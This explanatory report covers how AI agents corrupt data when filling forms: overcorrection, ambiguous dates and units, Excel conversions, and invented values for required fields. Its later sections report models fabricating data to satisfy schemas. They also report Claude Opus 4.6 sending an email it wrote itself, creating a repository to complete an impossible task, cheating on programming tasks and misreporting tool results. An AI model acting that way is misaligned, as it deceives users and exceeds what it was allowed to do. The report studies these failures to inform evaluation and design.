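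Archives can have good reasons to want corrections too. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, asked teams to repair faulty transcripts of old newspapers and books. A search for a word will miss every page where a scanner garbled it, so the organisers scored how well teams recovered the correct word forms and ignored capitals and punctuation. Uncorrected errors can also lead AI systems to give wrong answers. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026), an AI system was asked which king Witeric deposed and answered "Liuva 11", because a scanner had misread the Roman numeral in "Liuva II".

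### When correction does more harm than good

Correction can leave the data worse, even for users who want errors fixed. The outcome depends on the share of values that are wrong at the start (*e*), the share of wrong values that the model repairs (*r*), and the share of right values that it damages (*d*). A value is right if it is what the user wants in the target field, so if the user wants an exact copy, "Jonson Electrcal Ltd" is right and any change to it is damage.

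Out of *N* values, *N·e* are wrong, and the model repairs *N·e·r* of them. The other *N·(1−e)* are right, and the model damages *N·(1−e)·d*. Correction therefore reduces the number of errors only if

*e·r > (1−e)·d*.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 values are wrong, and the model corrects 80% of the wrong values but introduces errors into 1% of the right ones. It corrects 80 values and makes 99 others wrong, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 119. Even if it corrected all 100, there would still be 99 errors, only one fewer than before. The table uses the same two rates with different starting numbers of errors.

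| Wrong at the start, out of 10,000 | Repaired | Broken | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 102 |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 119 |
| 500 | 400 | 95 | 195 |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 480 |

At these rates, correction fixes more values than it breaks only if more than about 1.2% of the values are wrong to begin with. The threshold for a net benefit is higher if breaking a value does more harm than fixing one does good, which is likely because broken values tend to look plausible. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold is about 3.6%.

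*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for any step in which a model revises an earlier answer. If 75% of the answers are right at the start, the repair rate has to be more than three times the damage rate. At 95% it has to be more than 19 times, and at 99%, as in the example above, more than 99 times.

The two rates also depend on the task and on the information the model is given. When Reitich gave Mistral's solutions to 500 arithmetic problems to another model, Llama 3.2, it fixed 32 of the 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of the 419 right ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of Llama's 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones. An organisation that wants to know whether correction helps would need to measure both rates on its own records.

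Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe speech recordings and then correct its own transcripts, either with or without access to the audio. They measured the break-rate, which is the share of error-free transcripts that contain at least one error after correction.

| Recordings | Break-rate without the audio | Break-rate with the audio |
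|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% |

In one medical recording, the model changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing" when it had no access to the audio. A corrector that breaks 12.8% of correct transcripts would do more harm than good unless more than 11% of the transcripts were faulty at the start, even if it repaired every faulty one. The difference between correcting with and without the audio was not apparent from the usual measure, overall word error rate. On the medical recordings, correction lowered that rate by 0.88 percentage points without the audio and by 0.79 with it.

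These rates apply to whole utterances, which offer more chances for an error than a single form field, and they also count changes that affect only how a word is written. Gemini had stricter instructions when it lacked the audio, including one to leave a fragment unchanged if unsure, so the difference in instructions probably does not explain the extra damage. Kudryavtsev and colleagues did not find the same pattern in a second model, Voxtral, which rarely changed anything in its own transcripts when it lacked the audio. An agent that tidies its notes without rechecking the source is in much the same position as Gemini without the audio.

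Studies of document transcription fit the calculation. Ehrmann and colleagues report that language models could improve faulty transcripts significantly, but overcorrection was a recurring problem when the text had few errors. Gómez Rey and colleagues compared 13 ways of extracting text from historical studies and found that correction by a language model brought no systematic gain and often made accurate text worse. Their best method got 98.7% of characters right without such correction, which left little to repair. Models also don't always repair errors at a high rate. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (Liang and Zhang, 2025) reports that models including GPT-4o fell well short of humans at correcting spelling errors in images.

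### Asking for an exact copy

One remedy is to tell the agent to copy errors as they stand. Lee and colleagues tested this on two small models by warning them that the page might contain typos or scrambled words and telling them to transcribe everything "exactly as it appears". Under the ordinary prompt, shuffled words added 2.04 percentage points to the word error rate for Qwen3-VL-4B and 1.48 for Qwen3.5-4B. Under the new prompt, they added 1.07 and 1.04 points respectively.

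Across all the kinds of alteration, the instruction removed roughly 30% to 50% of the added errors, which included misreadings as well as corrections. But on pages with no altered words, it raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate from 0.29% to 0.66%. Switching on the models' reasoning mode made little further difference, because neither model wrote any reasoning.

In the Uruguayan study, Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" despite an instruction to keep the original spelling. The researchers did not run the models without that instruction, so it may have prevented other corrections. The evidence so far suggests that the instruction is worth including but does not guarantee a faithful copy. None of these tests involved an agent filling in a form. A useful retest would give current agents misspelt company names, once with "enter the details" and once with an instruction to keep apparent errors.

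### Copying as written and flagging the doubt

An agent can copy a suspicious value exactly and still flag it to the user. For example, it can enter "Jonson Electrcal Ltd" in the form and say that the name may contain two typing errors. The user can then check the company register, since the model cannot confirm the name from its knowledge of English alone.

If the model in the earlier example flags the 179 values it would have changed, 80 of the flags mark real errors and 99 are false alarms. A reviewer who checks them all and decides correctly reduces the number of wrong values from 100 to 20 without changing any correct ones. The reviewer has to make 179 checks, more than half of them unnecessary, so flagging makes most sense for fields where a mistake has serious consequences, such as legal names and account numbers.

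Flagging works only if the model marks uncertain readings, and models do not reliably do so even when instructed. Gardella and colleagues told models to mark unreadable text as illegible, but in one badly damaged passage, most of the models shown wrote plausible words instead. A model also cannot flag a correction if it reads "Electrcal" as "Electrical", because its notes never contain the original spelling.

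## When does reformatting change the value?

Unlike correcting spelling, changing a value's format is often part of the job. A form may only accept dates that start with the year or IBANs without spaces. Such a change is safe if a reader who sees only the result can recover the original meaning, and if someone set the formatting rule before the agent began copying.

The first condition fails when different source values become the same. If 00123 and 123 both become 123, nobody can tell later which one was in the source. Under the second condition, an agent can't pick a rule to suit each value. If it reads one date in a list as day first and the next as month first, no single rule can undo the result, even if each choice seemed sensible.

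The supplier's IBAN passes because its spaces only make it easier to read, and anyone can restore them in GB82WEST12345698765432 by adding one after every four characters. The phone number also passes, because replacing +44 with 0 turns +44 20 7946 0018 back into the British form.

If the company number loses its leading zeros, a reader who knows that British company numbers have eight characters can restore the zeros, but a program that searches a register for the exact text may find nothing. If customer numbers vary in length, even a careful reader can't tell how many zeros are missing.

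### Ambiguous dates

The date 03/04/2026 is a harder case. Rewriting it as 2026-04-03 gives a clear result, but it is correct only if the source used British order (day first), which can't be determined from the date alone.

A numeric date can be read as either day/month or month/day if the day is 12 or lower, which is true of 144 dates a year. The other 221 dates in an ordinary year have a day above 12, so only one order is possible. Twelve of the 144, such as 05/05, mean the same thing in either order. Reading a date in the wrong order therefore changes 132 of the year's 365 dates, or 36%.

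Software that handles only the obvious cases will therefore get most dates right and leave the rest wrong without flagging them. *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability of the NCCID* (Breger, Selby and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from a British database of chest scans and patient records from the COVID-19 pandemic. Three hospitals had used British date order in three fields that called for American order. The original cleaning software, which involved no language model, corrected a date only if it caused an error, for example because the month was above 12. It processed 67% of the affected dates correctly, close to the 64% expected if dates were spread evenly over the year, but produced 1,664 wrong dates without detecting them.

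The mistake showed up only in the data as a whole. Some patients appeared to have died before they were admitted, and suspiciously many dates fell on the 1st or 4th of a month. The hospitals had collected most of their data in January 2021 and April 2020, so swapping day and month turned months 1 and 4 into days 1 and 4. Breger and colleagues fixed this by swapping every date in those hospitals' affected fields, instead of judging each one separately.

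An agent can apply the same idea to a single document. If the supplier's record also contained 25/04/2026, its other dates would probably be day first too. Without such a clue, the supplier's British address makes 3 April likely, but the record could still have come from American software.

### Experiments with language models

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 examine how language models handle different date and number formats, and none found for this report measures how often an agent swaps day and month when filling in a form. The closest is *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, in which Kaye (2026) had five small models translate sentences between English and German. The English number 123,456 is written 123.456 in German, so a model that leaves it unchanged makes it a thousand times smaller. Kaye gave each translated value one point for being correct and one for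 following the local format.

The best model, Qwen3-4B, scored 92.2% for numbers translated into German but only 64.1% for dates translated into English. These scores understate how often the value was preserved, because a correct date written out in words could count as wrong. But some errors did change the value. A model turned "14 Uhr", which is 2 pm, into 2:30 pm, and some dates were missing the day. Kaye accepted both British and American readings of a date, so the test could not detect when the day and month were swapped.

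Adding the formatting rules to the prompt raised the average score across the five models from 50.3% to 53.3%. When the prompt also named the country, the score rose from 49.8% to 53.8%. Only the second gain was statistically significant by Kaye's own threshold. All five models had at most about eight billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the models behind current commercial agents.

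In a sample answer from *Kanana* (2025), a report on a Korean and English model, the model converted four dates to year-first form. It read 01/02/2022 as month first and 02-01-22 as day first, so both became 2 January. The other two dates, 12/31/2021 and 31-12-21, allow only those orders, so the model may have inferred one rule for dates with slashes and another for dates with hyphens. The answer included a warning that the year in the hyphenated dates could be ambiguous, but did not mention that 01/02/2022 could also be 1 February.

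A prompt can specify an output format without specifying how to read the input. *QueryGraph* (2026), a system that plans queries across several tools, prompts a model to write full dates as MM/DD/YYYY. Its example, "February 2, 2026", becomes 02/02/2026, which looks the same whether the month or the day comes first. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark about clock times and calendar dates, has a better set of permitted answers, because a model can abstain or return two readings of an ambiguous time. Most forms accept only one date, so an agent would have to report the second reading to the user.

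Researchers could test directly how agents read ambiguous dates by using the generator in *PRIMETIME* (2025), which writes dates in the styles of many countries. They could put 03/04/2026 into records with British clues, American clues or none, and count how often each agent enters 3 April or 4 March. They would need to score these as different dates while still accepting equivalent formats of the same date, as *UniToolCall* (2026) does by converting dates to a single format before comparing them.

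### Amounts, units and names

Amounts carry the same risk as dates. "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty on a German invoice but one and a quarter on a British one. Rounding, by contrast, always discards detail. In a field for whole pounds, £1,249.50 and £1,250.40 both become 1,250, so an agent should round only if the person who set that rule needs no more than the nearest pound.

A number can also become ambiguous if its unit is missing. The hospitals in the COVID-19 database reported D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, in units that differed by orders of magnitude, and the researchers had to confirm the units by telephone. They could not use the results for urea, another blood marker. Its typical range is 2 to 7 in one common unit and 6 to 20 in the other, so a value of 6.5 with no unit could be in either.

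Splitting a name into first and last can change its meaning even when every letter is copied correctly. "Mary Jane Smith" usually has two given names and one surname, while "Ana García López" has one given name and two surnames. An agent that always treats the last word as the surname puts "García" in the first-name box. The mistake is easy to miss because joining the boxes restores the full name, but a search for the surname "García López" will fail.

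### Changes forced by the target field

An exact copy can still go wrong if the target field alters or reinterprets what it receives. The supplier's IBAN has 22 characters without spaces and 27 with them. If a box keeps only the first 22 characters, pasting the spaced version leaves "GB82 WEST 1234 5698 76" and loses the last four digits. The agent has to remove the spaces before pasting to preserve the value.

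The legal name is 20 characters long, so a box that holds 18 would cut it to "Jonson Electrcal L". An agent that enters a tidier abbreviation instead has made up a name that appears in no register. Some boxes also have an input mask, a template that fixes how the typed characters are arranged. If the mask puts the month first, an agent that types 03/04/2026 unchanged has entered March 4.

Drop-down lists and schemas can leave out the right option. In AWS's documentation page *Anthropic Claude tool use*, an example weather tool allows only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as the unit. If a form had the same list and the source gave 300 kelvin, the agent would have to convert the reading, for example to 26.85 degrees Celsius. If it selected "celsius" but left the number at 300, the entry would fit the list but record a temperature about 273 degrees too high.

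People under pressure to complete a form also substitute a value they have for the one requested. The COVID-19 database asked for the pressure of oxygen in the blood, but hospitals more often measure oxygen saturation. Seventeen hospitals entered saturation in that field, four entered pressure, and one entered a mixture. The researchers could mostly separate the two because their usual ranges differ. If an agent entered a delivery date in the field for an order date, the value's range would not reveal the error.

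### Spreadsheets and gene names

Spreadsheet software can change a value after the agent has entered it correctly. According to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, Excel by default turns 00123 into 123, keeps only the first 15 digits of a longer number, reads 123E5 as a number in scientific notation and treats JAN1 as a date. It does this to values that are typed, pasted or opened from a text file. Copying and pasting the company number therefore keeps the model from altering it, but Excel can still change it.

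Biologists have documented the problem for more than 20 years. In *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004), Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues reported that their programs kept rejecting certain gene names as unknown because Excel had converted them to dates. DEC1, a gene linked to cancer, had become 1-DEC. At least 30 gene names were at risk, as were more than 2,000 laboratory identifiers that looked like scientific notation because they had an E between digits. The original names could not be recovered from the converted cells, and the errors had already reached public databases.

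Excel errors in gene names remained common even after they were publicised. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, drew attention to them again with a survey of 18 journals, in which about a fifth of the articles with Excel gene lists contained such errors. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, checked 11,117 articles published between 2014 and 2020 and found errors in 30.9%. The figure is higher partly because their detector was better and also recognised dates that Excel had turned into five-digit day counts. The yearly share barely changed, from 30.1% in 2014 to 31.4% in 2020.

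Whether a value changes also depends on the software and its language settings. In tests by Abeysooriya and colleagues, Excel and Google Sheets converted gene names, while LibreOffice and Gnumeric did not. In some files, the gene AGO2 became 2 August, probably because Excel was running in a language such as Italian, in which August is "agosto". An agent could therefore enter the same value in two copies of a spreadsheet program with different language settings and get different results.

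The committee responsible for naming human genes eventually renamed 27 of them, according to *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022). MARCH1, for example, became MARCHF1. In October 2023, Microsoft broadly released an Excel setting that turns off the conversions, as MyBroadband reported in *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023).

The setting does not prevent every conversion. Excel may still read JAN-1 as a date, and Fifadra notes in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* that the conversions cannot be disabled while a macro, a small program inside the spreadsheet, is running. According to The Wiert Corner (2023), a developer's blog, the setting also does not stop Excel from removing the plus sign from international phone numbers, so an agent that correctly wrote +442079460018 could leave 442079460018 in the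 cell. Formatting the cells as text before entering anything avoids most of these changes.

### The missing line break

Values can also change between the model and the tool it calls. Until Claude Sonnet 4.5, tool calls by Anthropic's models sometimes lost the newline, an invisible line-break character, at the end of a text value. Anthropic's *Key improvements over Sonnet 4* describes the correction as a bug fix and gives the example of a to-do list that had lost its final newline. AWS has published the same notice. Neither company says which component was at fault, but this kind of fix suggests it was the software that handles tool calls.

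A missing newline rarely matters in a form box, but it can in a text file that another program has to read. The repair also means that tools may now receive newlines they never had to handle before. The source code of *sparrow-providers 0.9.3*, a library that interprets tool calls, guards against unwanted changes with a comment that forbids trimming a value declared as text or turning it into a number. When a value is wrong, it is therefore worth comparing what the model wrote with what the tool received before blaming the model.

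### Conversion rules for the supplier's record

The table is for a form whose owner wants dates with the year first, phone numbers in international form and IBANs without spaces, and has confirmed that the supplier writes dates in British order. The table omits the VAT number because there is no source value to convert.

| Field | Source form | Target form | Rule | If the rule does not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
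| Legal name | Jonson Electrcal Ltd | Jonson Electrcal Ltd | Copy every character. | If the name does not fit, ask for an approved short form. |
| Company number | 00447710 | 00447710 | Enter it as text and keep all eight characters. | If the field accepts only quantities, report that it will drop the zeros. |
| Order reference | 7700700070 | 7700700070 | Enter it as text and copy every digit. | If the field is too short, stop, because a shortened reference could match another order. |
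| Date | 03/04/2026 | 2026-04-03 | Read the day first and write the year first. | If the source's order is in doubt, look for a date in the same document with a day above 12, and otherwise ask. |
| Phone | 020 7946 0018 | +442079460018 | Replace the first zero with +44 and remove the spaces. | If the country is unclear, ask before adding a code. |
| IBAN | GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 | GB82WEST12345698765432 | Remove the spaces and nothing else. | If the result does not have 22 characters, return to the source and do not pad or trim it. |

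## Why do agents invent values for empty fields?

An agent may have to fill in a customer's form that requires a VAT number when the supplier's record doesn't have one. If the agent writes GB and nine plausible digits, the form goes through, and the error may surface only when somebody looks the number up. The form is part of the cause, because some models that admit in ordinary prose that information is missing will make it up when a field can't be left empty.

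### One question in three formats

The most direct evidence comes from *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), a July preprint by an independent researcher. Usman showed thirteen models 40 social media posts on subjects such as health claims, city policy and personal finance, and asked them to describe how people had reacted. Each post included engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the replies themselves, so the text never contained the answer. For each post, Usman varied only the format of the answer.

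In the first format, the models wrote two to four sentences of prose. In the second, they filled in a schema that let them choose "insufficient_evidence" from a list or enter null. The third format was a schema with neither option. It required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction.

A program scored the schema answers by checking whether the fields held concrete values. Another language model judged the prose answers, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time. Some posts came with three replies that all supported the same answer, so a model that always claimed to lack evidence would have been detectable.

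The table shows how often each model invented a reaction. Each model gave 40 answers per schema, except Claude Opus, which gave 53.

| Model | Prose | Schema with a way out | Schema with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
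| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction once in 40 prose answers, never when it had a way to avoid answering, and every time when the fields were required. It reported that opinion was mixed and listed three themes from replies it had not seen. The sample is too small to estimate the rates precisely, but its size can't explain the difference between prose and required fields. The 95% confidence intervals are 0% to 13% for prose and 91% to 100% for required fields.

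Ten of the thirteen models invented reactions in 100% of their answers when the fields were required. Eight of those ten had already done so in at least 82% of their prose answers, so required fields could raise their rates by at most 18 percentage points. The clearest evidence that a required field causes invention comes from GPT-5.5, with some support from the smaller Gemma model.

The Claude models differed from the others and from one another. Given required fields, Haiku refused all 40 times and explained in prose why it could not fill them in honestly. Opus refused 39 out of 53 times. Sonnet filled them in, but it had also invented reactions in nearly all of its prose answers. Usman concludes that resistance to invention comes from training, not size, because the mid-sized model did worst. That may be right, but the three models belong to different generations, and Usman did not examine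 how Anthropic trained them.

Adding a "not known" option to the schema helped only some models. GPT-5.5 used it every time, Opus 91% of the time, Haiku 42%, Gemma 4 26B 40% and Sonnet 10%. The other open models almost never used it. A company that adds this option still has to check that its model uses it.

Refusing can also cause problems, because many programs expect the model's reply in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and can't process an explanation in prose. Such a program would handle Haiku's honest refusal like a crash. On these posts, GPT-5.5 with an alternative to inventing a value was the only combination that never invented anything and never broke the format.

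### Closed lists and free text

A second test used 20 customer support tickets. Each included details such as the length of the call, its priority and the number of earlier contacts, and a note that nobody had transcribed the call. The schema asked for the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quote. Usman reports GPT-5.5's results for each field when all three fields were required.

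| Field | Type | Invented, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Choice from a closed list | 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum number of entries | 3 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 |

Given a high priority and three earlier contacts, GPT-5.5 chose "frustrated" from a closed list. In the free-text quote field, it wrote that no quote was available. A closed list allows such an answer only if its designer included it as an option.

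The same difference should affect the supplier's form. If the VAT box accepts any text, an agent can honestly write "not provided". If the form instead has a menu that asks whether the supplier is registered for VAT and offers only "yes" and "no", either answer is a claim that the record does not support. A text box that accepts only GB and nine digits also gives the agent no way to report that the number is missing.

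None of the three Claude models invented anything about the customers in any of the formats. With required fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose all 20 times. Opus replied in its own JSON format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program would still reject this reply as the wrong format, but a developer could easily change the program to recognise it. When the tickets included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals were due to the missing evidence rather than a general tendency to refuse forms.

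Sonnet's results are the most puzzling because it invented a crowd's mood 90% of the time but never invented a customer's words. One possible reason is that a made-up quotation is obviously a fabrication, whereas a made-up list of themes resembles a summary. A model's record on one kind of form is a poor guide to its behavior on another.

### When software enforces the schema

GPT-5.5 and the Claude models received the schema in their instructions, through OpenAI's and Anthropic's command-line programs. They could ignore it, as Haiku did when it refused in prose. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every token that would break the schema.

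For example, suppose a VAT number is missing from the source, and the model gives a probability of 96% to null, 3% to a number that starts with GB and 1% to the words "not provided". Without restrictions, it will almost always write null. A schema that forbids null doesn't change these estimates, but the software discards every option the schema forbids and scales up the rest. If the schema accepts any text, the invented number now has a probability of 75% and "not provided" has 25%. If it accepts only GB followed by nine digits, the model invents a number every time.

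Usman ran an enforced version of the social media test on five open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. When the models had no way to report a missing value, they invented reactions in 98% to 100% of their answers. This was expected, since the closed lists accepted only reactions.

The more informative test kept the option to report insufficient evidence among the permitted tokens. All five models still invented a reaction in all 40 answers. They never used the option for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Two of them used it for a fourth field, the level of controversy, 12 times in total. In a typical answer of this kind, the model called the sentiment positive, listed three themes, quoted a reaction nobody had written and then reported insufficient evidence about the controversy.

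Usman argues that the models could clearly produce the option but avoided it when using it would have meant giving no answer. A simpler explanation is that enforcement made the option available without making it more likely. The same five models had invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so they probably gave "insufficient evidence" a low probability in any format.

The paper also refers to 203 enforced answers, but five models with 40 answers each make 200. The other three may come from a Gemma model that the paper leaves out of this comparison because it mostly returned nothing. The difference is too small to affect the result. A larger limitation is that the enforced test did not include GPT-5.5 or any Claude model, so we don't know what Haiku would write if it could not refuse.

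### Telling the model not to guess

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to invent values. Usman instructed six models not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, with answers written in prose, this instruction cut the rate of invention from 39% to 4%. When the answers had required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models).

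Of the other two models, Opus mostly avoided inventing values with or without the instruction. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, invented values every time without the instruction and never with it. When given the instruction, it entered null in every field. The schema did not allow null, so constrained decoding would have blocked those entries.

Each model gave only ten answers in this part of the study. A model that invents a value in all ten could have a true invention rate as low as 72%, so the instruction may have had a modest effect that the test was too small to detect. The instruction did not stop GPT-5.5 from inventing values. An organisation that has tested such an instruction in a chat window should test it again with the model filling in a schema.

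### Names, numbers and addresses

Nobody appears to have replicated the study yet, and its main fields require judgement. A model can guess a crowd's mood from 12,400 likes, but it can't infer a missing VAT number from the rest of the record. Models might therefore invent fewer identifiers than sentiments. But their training data includes many VAT numbers, so they can easily produce one in the right format.

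In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, despite having permission not to answer. The model dates from 2024 and was answering from memory rather than from a document, but the request resembles a form field with a fixed format.

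The researchers also explain why a model can produce a convincing date without knowing the right one. The format of a birthday is easy to learn, but nothing about a person's name predicts the date, so the model can learn a particular birthday only from texts that mention it. The researchers show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has learned only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. VAT numbers also have a regular format, but a small supplier's number may appear in the training text once or not at all.

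In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that GPT-5.2 filled in an invoice schema with invented values when given empty or meaningless input. The email field did not contain a valid address. The instructions had told the model to leave every field at its default value if it could not extract meaningful data. This happened in OpenAI's test interface, and the developer could not reproduce it by calling the model directly, so the interface may have contributed.

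*Strange problem with AI extrtaction of Address data* (Alexey_Gusev, 2026) describes using an AI feature of Airtable, a database service, to extract names, addresses and order numbers from completed PDF forms. The feature left the address blank in about half of the records, even though previews of those records showed it correctly. After the user raised the feature's randomness setting to medium, it filled the blanks with addresses unrelated to the documents.

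A higher randomness setting makes a model more likely to choose tokens other than the most probable one. If leaving the field blank was the most probable choice, raising the setting would have made less probable choices, such as an invented street, more likely. This fits what the user saw, but one account is not enough to establish the cause. A week earlier, a similar prompt had produced fewer than ten errors on more than 200 similar documents, and the user could not explain the change.

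Larger studies of data extraction do not isolate the problem. *HUGO-CS* is a dataset about cold spray, a method of coating surfaces with metal powder, that a language model helped to extract from research papers. *HUGO-CS* (2026) reports that the model averaged 94.55% accuracy across the fields, but that it often filled certain fields with summaries of information already elsewhere in the record, while human annotators more often left them empty. The papers supported those entries, so they were not invented, but they suggest that the model had a stronger tendency than people to fill empty fields.

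*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) shows that output can follow a schema and still contain wrong values. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time, but models that followed it more than 97% of the time still got between 17% and 31% of individual values wrong. These figures cover all kinds of wrong values, and the benchmark does not report how many were in fields that should have been empty.

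*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for complex documents, counts invented values separately from omissions. A direct test of form filling could do the same. Researchers could give current agents supplier records with and without a VAT number, and vary whether the field accepts null, any text, or only GB followed by nine digits. The share of missing numbers that each agent invents would show how much the field's design affects whether agents invent facts.

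### Strict formats and optional honesty

Usman suggests that models invent values because developers train them to treat the format as a strict rule and admitting ignorance as only a preference, so they follow the format when the two conflict. The study did not examine any developer's training methods, but the way companies present their products fits the claim that models are trained to treat the format as a strict rule.

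OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the guide to its feature for enforcing schemas, tells developers to mark every field as required and says the model will not leave any of them out. The guide warns that this "can result in hallucinations if the input is completely unrelated to the schema", and suggests instructing the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. The supplier's record is a harder case that the warning doesn't cover, because the record fits the form well and lacks only one value.

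OpenAI uses the unit of temperature in a weather tool as its example of a required field that is meant to accept null. The schema allows the field to be text or null, but lists only F and C as possible values. Under the rules of JSON Schema, the language developers use to write such schemas, that list excludes null. OpenAI's software may still allow null, so anyone who copies the pattern should check that the model can return it.

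The order of the fields may also matter. OpenAI's models fill them in the order the schema lists them, and each new value depends partly on those already written. A reply in the forum thread about invoices points out that once the model has produced an invoice number, a made-up date and total become more plausible continuations. The reply recommends starting the schema with a choice between an ordinary invoice and a result such as "insufficient_info", so that the model can report missing information before it writes any details. Nobody in the thread tested whether this reduces invention.

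### The reward for guessing

Another explanation is that the tests used to score models reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that developers tune their models to do well on such tests and so teach them to guess. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rate an admission of uncertainty below an answer that contained a hallucination.

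They propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t/(1−t)* points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p − (1−p)·t/(1−t)*,

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50% a wrong answer costs one point, and with 90% it costs nine. A model that wants the best score should then answer only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

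In form filling, the incentive to guess depends on the test. A blank is never the right answer in the tests that Kalai and colleagues describe, but a form-filling test can include fields that should stay empty and give a point for leaving them blank. Let *q* be the model's estimate of the probability that the source holds no value, and *g* the probability that a guess is right if the source does hold one. A blank then scores *q* points on average, and a guess scores *(1−q)·g*.

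For a menu with three equally likely options, *g* is one third, so guessing scores better on average than leaving the field blank whenever *q* is below 25%. For a VAT number, *g* is practically zero, so a blank almost always scores better. A test that includes missing values can therefore reward blanks for identifiers while encouraging guesses in menus, unless it deducts points for invented values.

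The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, but it does not show how much of the invention in real products comes from scoring. Measuring that would require training the same model under both scoring rules. A general habit of guessing cannot fully explain GPT-5.5's results, because the model almost never guessed in prose. The pressure to complete the format seems to matter more in its case. A habit of guessing is a more natural explanation for models that invented reactions in every format, as most of the open models did.

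### When the source never reaches the model

Sometimes a value exists but is missing from the model's input. An upload may fail, a scan may yield no readable text, or the software may drop an old screenshot to make room in the context. The agent still has instructions to enter details from an invoice that the user can see, but the model has nothing to copy.

This situation could be more dangerous than the one in the support tickets, which included a note about the missing transcript that the models could notice. A dropped image may leave no trace, while the rest of the conversation still refers to it. If an earlier message named the supplier, the model can also use that name to make the invented details look right.

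Some evidence that models hallucinate when input is missing comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published with the model in February. An automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training found hallucination among other problems, especially when a simulated user seemed to expect the model to see input that was missing. The reviewers found at least a few such cases but give no rate. The transcripts came from unfinished versions of the model, so they do not show how the released version behaves.

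The forum report about invoices is another example, since the developer supplied empty input and got back a completed invoice. The Airtable case might be one too. If the preview had access to the address and the full run did not, the model would have been filling in for an address that existed but was missing from its input. The user's account is not enough to tell whether this happened.

Allowing null only partly solves the problem of a source document that never reaches the model. If an agent enters null for the VAT number because the model never received the invoice, a later reader will think the invoice had no VAT number. A schema can avoid this confusion by providing a separate result for a missing document. Developers investigating an invented value also need a record of exactly what the model received, because the finished form looks the same whether the source lacked the value or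 never arrived.

### Agents that act on what they made up

An agent with access to other software can create the source it was supposed to find. Anthropic tested this by altering computer environments to make the assigned tasks impossible. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to forward an email that was not in the user's inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself, using hallucinated information, and sent it. In another task, it had to label an issue in a software repository that did not exist, so it created the repository and an issue to label.

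Opus 4.6 used unapproved workarounds like this more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged them. The published rates cover all such workarounds, including ways around broken websites, so they do not measure how often it invented an email. The tasks were also designed to be impossible, so the rates are a poor estimate of how often it uses workarounds in everyday work.

Instructions did have some effect in a related test with impossible programming tasks. Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of them under minimal instructions, and on 23% when the prompt asked it to report unreasonable tasks instead. This suggests that such an instruction can reduce bad workarounds without eliminating them, although faking a solution to a programming task is not the same as inventing a value.

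The training review also found invented stock prices, false accounts of what a tool had returned, and claims to have used tools that had failed or that the model had never called. Any of these can end up in a form. For example, if an agent fails to look up a VAT number but reports one anyway, the next step may copy the invented number into the form exactly. An agent can also invent the arguments of a tool call, and an invented customer number could open somebody else's record.

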